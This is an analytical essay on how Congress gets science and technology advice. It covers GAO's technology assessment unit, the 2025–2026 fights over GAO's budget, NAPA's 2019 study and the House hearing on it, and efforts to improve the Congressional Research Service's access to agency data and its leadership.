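In Recommendation 136, the committee asked GAO to report each year on how much money the government could save by carrying out the GAO advice it had not yet followed. GAO now does so. In its July 2024 report, it estimated savings of $106 billion to $208 billion, and by October 2025 its estimate had risen to between $132 billion and $251 billion.

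Recommendation 137 asked GAO to report to committees each year on legislation that could help with its most important open recommendations. According to the House Subcommittee on Modernization, GAO has begun producing the report and briefs committee staff on the options. Kilmer and Timmons also introduced a bill to require GAO to publish this kind of information, and the House passed it in July 2022.

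Both reports are useful for oversight but of little use for technology assessment. Policy options in an assessment are not recommendations, so neither report would include an option that Congress ignored.

Recommendation 140, on modernizing all the support agencies, was broader. The Modernization Subcommittee took up GAO's part in it at a hearing on September 27, 2023, about the agency's plans and possible updates to the 1970s laws that govern it. The witnesses were Dan Lips of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank; Tim Persons, a former GAO chief scientist at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers; and James-Christian Blockwood of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government. The hearing did not lead to a Subcommittee bill on GAO in that Congress, and both of the Subcommittee's bills were about CRS.

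The Select Committee also wanted the support agencies to do more to reach members. GAO's senior officials now act as "ambassadors" to individual offices, including those of members who do not lead a committee or subcommittee. If the ambassadors bring in the regular users that OTA lacked, they could help STAA's future more than another increase in its output would.

### The fight over GAO's budget

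STAA grew while GAO's budget was growing. Congress raised GAO's annual appropriation from $590 million in fiscal 2019 to $812 million in fiscal 2024, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress’s Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*, and then kept it at that level.

GAO requested $933.9 million for fiscal 2026, as Dodaro told House appropriators in *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). On June 23, 2025, their subcommittee voted 6–4 along party lines to cut GAO's budget by almost half, to $415.4 million. Democrats called the cut political retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld money appropriated by Congress, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025).

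Two days later Dodaro warned appropriators in a letter that GAO would immediately have to cut at least 2,200 people, or 63 percent of its workforce. He said in the letter, which MeriTalk quoted, that GAO's capacity in science and technology "would regress" and that it would lose highly specialized staff. If STAA had lost the same share of its staff, it would have had about 55 to 65 people left, not many more than it started with.

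The full committee kept the cut. The passage on GAO in the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) does not mention technology assessment, but it directs GAO to start a pilot on setting deadlines for its recommendations.

The cut did not become law, and the final act gave GAO $811.9 million, the same as in the two previous years. But because pay and health insurance costs keep rising, that amount pays for fewer people. GAO's workforce was set to fall from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 in fiscal 2026.

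Gabriel Duffany argued in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (2025) that the proposed cut was a reason to bring back OTA. The argument has some force, because a dispute over presidential spending powers, unrelated to technology, had put STAA in danger. But a separate agency would not necessarily be safer. Congress closed OTA in 1995 with little difficulty, whereas GAO works for the leaders of more than 90 percent of standing committees and kept its funding in 2026. A new OTA with a $6 million budget would probably have fewer defenders.

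The same dispute has continued over fiscal 2027. GAO asked for $860 million, which would still mean shrinking to 3,210 full-time positions. On May 20, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, about a quarter less than it has now, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The bill would also stop the comptroller general from suing over withheld funds without specific authorization from Congress. Senate Republicans' November draft would give GAO the full $860 million and omit the limit on lawsuits, according to Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026). As of early December, the two chambers had not agreed, and GAO's temporary funding was due to expire on December 11.

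GAO has also lacked a permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025. A Senate committee has advanced Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, but Thom Tillis, who sponsored the 2019 Senate bill to revive OTA, is keeping him out of a group vote on nominees, as Heckman reported in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026). The next permanent head will decide how much of GAO's budget goes to STAA and how many assessments it can start without a request.

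## Strengthening the Congressional Research Service and Congress's own expertise

Most questions that members of Congress ask about science will never lead to a GAO assessment. A staff member may need to know this week whether a constituent's worry about smart meters is justified, and questions like that usually go to CRS. CRS handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal 2018, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), and published or updated about 3,000 reports and other products.

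CRS began in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service. A 1970 law gave it its present name and greatly expanded its duties. In 2019 it had about 600 staff, more than 400 of them analysts, lawyers and information specialists. It had a separate science policy division from 1964 until 1999, when a reorganization moved the division's staff to other units. The Resources, Science and Industry Division now does much of the science work, and at least three other divisions do some.

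### Quick answers and long studies

Most of CRS's answers are short. In 2022 it gave 36,222 answers by email and 22,212 by telephone, but wrote only 2,754 confidential memoranda, according to figures quoted by Kosar. CRS staff told NAPA that a typical request is "I want to regulate a large technology company. How could I do that?" The analyst weighs the options by their legal basis, likely effects and political support, and sends the office a confidential memo. If many offices ask about the same subject, CRS writes a general report, which the public can also read.

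A technology assessment takes a year or two, goes through outside review and is published. CRS answers members confidentially, so they can ask basic questions or explore unpopular ideas without embarrassment, but outsiders can't check most of what it produces. Any member can ask CRS for help, whereas GAO works mainly for committee leaders.

CRS does not do formal technology assessments or horizon scanning, and its reports look no further ahead than the next two legislative cycles. It also avoids telling members what to do, although some members told NAPA they wanted a scientific adviser to do this. Its staff shrank by 28 percent between 1979 and 2015, though some people, including CRS employees, attribute this to better technology.

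### What NAPA found

In 2018 Congress directed the Congressional Research Service (CRS) to hire the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) to study the science advice available to lawmakers. NAPA had to list the existing resources, assess whether Congress needed a separate body such as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and say whether that body would duplicate existing work. A panel of five NAPA fellows oversaw the study, and its staff interviewed 127 people. The study team sorted the help Congress needed into six categories.

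| Kind of help | Usual time | What NAPA found in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | One hour to three weeks | CRS generally met the need |
| Personal advice from experts | Ongoing | CRS gave some, but offices wanted more |
| Introductions to outside experts | Ongoing | Modest gap |
| Short and medium-length reports | One to twelve months | Modest gap, which CRS and GAO were trying to fill |
| Technology assessments | One to two years | GAO generally met the need |
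| Horizon scanning | Six to eighteen months | No agency had the job |

These findings rely heavily on interviews. The study team could not review CRS's confidential work in any depth, and interviewees disagreed about whether GAO's assessments were as thorough as OTA's had been.

The panel recommended building up CRS and GAO and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. House and Senate leaders would jointly appoint the advisor, who would have up to ten staff and about $5 million a year to start with. The office would publish an annual horizon scan, help major committees recruit their own science advisors, and pay those advisors' salaries from a central fund. The advisor would also chair a coordinating council of CRS, GAO and the National Academies, but could not give CRS or GAO orders. An independent review would take place after two years.

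The panel wanted GAO to have a core team that would write assessments and shorter studies but do no audits. Michael McCord, a panel member and former Pentagon comptroller, later explained that agency staff may not talk openly to a GAO scientist if they think GAO will use the conversation in an audit.

### Why the panel passed over OTA

The panel rated three options: building up CRS and GAO alone, doing that and adding the advisor, or creating a new agency. It rated the new agency and the advisor plan equally on how well they would meet Congress's needs and how hard they would be to set up. The two options differed only in how likely they were to last, where the advisor plan scored high and the new agency low. The panel reasoned that Congress needs the Congressional Budget Office to complete a budget resolution but can pass laws without a technology agency. It also feared that a third agency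 would duplicate the work of CRS and GAO.

Thomas (2019) reports in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that the House had approved $6 million for OTA, but Senate appropriators had left it out of their bill, saying they wanted to see NAPA's report first. Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Mark Takano, complained that it was not NAPA's job to decide what Congress could defend. He thought the advisor's office would be "much less defendable" than an OTA with a bipartisan board of lawmakers.

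Beckelman had a point. The panel doubted a new agency because Congress can pass laws without one, but Congress can also pass laws without a science advisor, so the same doubt applies to the panel's own proposal. A $5 million office is cheap to keep, but few people would miss it if Congress closed it.

The House Science Committee took up the dispute on December 5, 2019, three weeks after NAPA released the report. McCord told the members that the panel did not oppose reviving OTA. But Congress had chosen not to do it for almost 25 years, and he thought it better to start small and expand later if necessary. This did little to satisfy OTA's supporters, as the hearing record shows (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Experts Needed*, 2020). When Sean Casten asked for a reason unrelated to politics, McCord answered that a modest approach was more likely to succeed, which Casten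 called "a political conclusion."

Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, said NAPA's study team had told committee staff that it had not fully considered a renewed OTA and had assumed GAO would do the assessments. McCord denied that the panel had failed to assess the idea. The panel did rate a new agency that would have written medium-length studies, scanned for trends and put members in touch with experts, but GAO would have kept technology assessment, which had been OTA's main job. The panel did not compare costs, which McCord said Congress had not asked it to do.

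Republicans on the committee were more sympathetic to the panel. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who had been in the House when OTA closed, thought its admirers saw the past through "rose-colored glasses." Bill Posey of Florida said most people in his district would need a compelling argument for starting an agency that had failed once and whose work others were already doing.

### Can Congress use the advice it gets?

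NAPA's panel thought that Congress's weak absorptive capacity (the ability of members and staff to find, understand and use expert information) was as much of a problem as the supply of advice. Only 17 of the 535 members in 2019 had a professional background in science or technology, not counting doctors, and four of those were venture capitalists. Full-time committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. Committees and subcommittees were holding 63 percent fewer meetings than in 1979 and 1980, so members had less time to learn their subjects.

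Some congressional offices never answered the study team's requests, and others were too busy to discuss the report. Thomas counted 24 current congressional staff and one sitting member, Bill Foster, among the 127 people interviewed. The poor response supports the panel's point that offices are overworked, but it also makes the panel's account of what Congress wants less reliable, since the busiest offices were probably the least represented.

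Another report won't help staff who have no time to read it. McCord told the Science Committee that nobody on the witness panel could "create more time in your day." Two examples that OTA's supporters gave at the hearing support his argument more than theirs. Foster, a physicist, said Congress would have saved tens of billions of dollars on missile defense if it had paid attention to what OTA wrote in the 1980s. Congress already had that study and ignored it. Casten said anyone with a master's degree could have proved on the back of a napkin that FutureGen, a carbon capture project in Illinois, was unworkable. That kind of calculation calls for an engineer on the staff rather than a two-year assessment.

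Engineers on staff can't do everything, though. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Science Committee, said that many of the committee's staff had PhDs but still could not replace OTA. Laura Manley of Harvard's Belfer Center, who had led a study of the same problem, gave the example of whether to break up the big technology companies, where experts disagree and no single office has time to work through all the options. She called the choice between better staff and a better support agency a false one. An office needs its own experts to judge what outside experts say, especially when the outside experts contradict each other.

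Staff also leave. Don Beyer said the young people he hired were so underpaid that he could count on them for maybe 18 months before they left for something else, such as law school. An institution can keep what they learned and help the staff who remain. Two former chairs of OTA's board called the people who wrote its major assessments "shared staff." Peter Blair of the National Academies, a former assistant director of OTA, recalled that after finishing an assessment, they were available to every committee and often to individual members.

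Congress's limited ability to use scientific advice is a good reason to hire more scientists and pay them better, but it is a weak argument for doing without an advisory institution. It also means that an institution whose experts spend much of their time answering questions would suit Congress better than one that mainly publishes.

### What the Select Committee recommended

The Select Committee did not take up NAPA's proposals for an advisor or a coordinating council. It did more on staffing, mostly by trying to improve retention. NAPA had found that key policy staff earned about a third less than people in comparable executive branch jobs. In 2021 the Select Committee recommended separating the limit on House staff pay from members' salaries, which have been frozen since 2009. Speaker Nancy Pelosi made the change that August and set the new limit at $199,300, more than an ordinary member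 earns. Offices can now pay experienced scientists more competitive salaries if their budgets allow it.

The committee also wanted the House to give interns and fellows more support. Fellowships are a cheap way to bring in scientists, since outside groups often pay for them, but most fellows leave after a year. None of these measures requires a committee to hire a scientist, and none provides the separate money NAPA proposed for hiring one.

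In December 2021 the Select Committee made recommendations on the support agencies and the use of evidence in policymaking, having heard from the heads of CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office earlier that year. Recommendation 140 called for a review of whether the agencies' legal authorities needed updating, and Recommendation 133 called for better access to federal data. The recommendations aimed to make existing agencies work better, but did not assign horizon scanning to any of them.

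The Modernization Subcommittee began with a hearing on CRS on April 26, 2023. The witnesses included CRS's director, Mary Mazanec, and Joseph Dunne, a former director in the European Parliament's research service. The members agreed that CRS's governing law needed a broader overhaul in the long run, but that access to data should come first.

### The fight for agency data

The 1970 law requires federal agencies to give CRS information only when CRS is working for a committee. That made sense when committees did most of Congress's work. But in fiscal 2023 CRS answered more than 57,000 requests from individual members and other offices, and for those it has to rely on the agencies' goodwill.

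Agencies usually cooperate with CRS voluntarily, but Robert Newlen, then CRS's interim director, told the Subcommittee in March 2024 that some had told CRS to file a freedom of information request, as any member of the public could. Others had asked for the name of the congressional office making the request, which CRS must keep confidential. CRS had been trying to get two sets of data since 2017. His testimony appears in the Committee on House Administration's *Modernizing the Congressional Research Service's Access to Data Act* (2024), the report on a bill to fix the problem.

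Matthew Glassman, a former CRS analyst, said that he usually got the data in the end, but that the trouble involved often discouraged him from trying. He said some ideas for reports were abandoned because everyone assumed the data would be impossible to get.

Stephanie Bice introduced the bill, H.R. 7593, that month with Derek Kilmer and one other member from each party. It would have required agencies to supply information for all of CRS's work, including requests from individual members and reports that CRS starts itself. CRS staff would have had to protect the material as strictly as the agency that supplied it, and would have faced the same penalties for leaks. The Congressional Budget Office expected no significant cost.

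The House passed the bill by voice vote on September 9, 2024. Three days later the Data Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that promotes the use of government data, opposed the House-passed version, objecting to how freely CRS could obtain information. The foundation's president, Nicholas Hart, had testified at the March hearing. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee and died there, according to LegiScan's *Modernizing the Congressional Research Service’s Access to Data Act*. There is no clear sign that anyone has reintroduced it.

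A similar bill for the Congressional Budget Office did much better, passing both chambers unanimously in the same Congress, according to the House Budget Committee's *The CBO Data Sharing Act Passes the Senate*. It was probably easier to accept because the office already had broad rights to agencies' data, while H.R. 7593 would have given CRS new rights.

The March 2024 hearing also covered H. Con. Res. 49, the Congressional Evidence-Based Policymaking Resolution, which would have created a commission to study how Congress could make better use of federal data when writing laws. The idea came from the Select Committee's December 2021 package. The resolution needed approval from both chambers but not the president's signature. It does not appear to have passed both chambers before that Congress ended in January 2025, when it would have lapsed.

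### New leadership at CRS

CRS has also had problems that a new statute would not solve. Roll Call's *New director named to lead Congressional Research Service* (2024) refers to years of concern about high turnover and low morale. Newlen came out of retirement to run CRS in July 2023. Karen Donfried, a former State Department official who had worked at CRS for ten years, took over in September 2024 for a ten-year term.

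The Librarian of Congress appoints CRS's director. President Trump fired the librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. Newlen, who had become her principal deputy in March, was acting librarian in February 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *Robert Randolph Newlen* (2026). The Library's part of the legislative branch bill funds CRS, and the House proposal that would have almost halved GAO's budget in 2025 would also have cut the Library's.

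In June 2026 Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chairs the Committee on House Administration, asked Donfried how CRS would balance speed against accuracy and depth when using AI for policy analysis, according to the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. Newlen had presented AI as a way to reduce CRS's workload. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, from First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, accepted that AI might make CRS more efficient but raised deeper questions about its effectiveness. AI might save analysts time on routine requests, but they would still have no right to the agency data they request.
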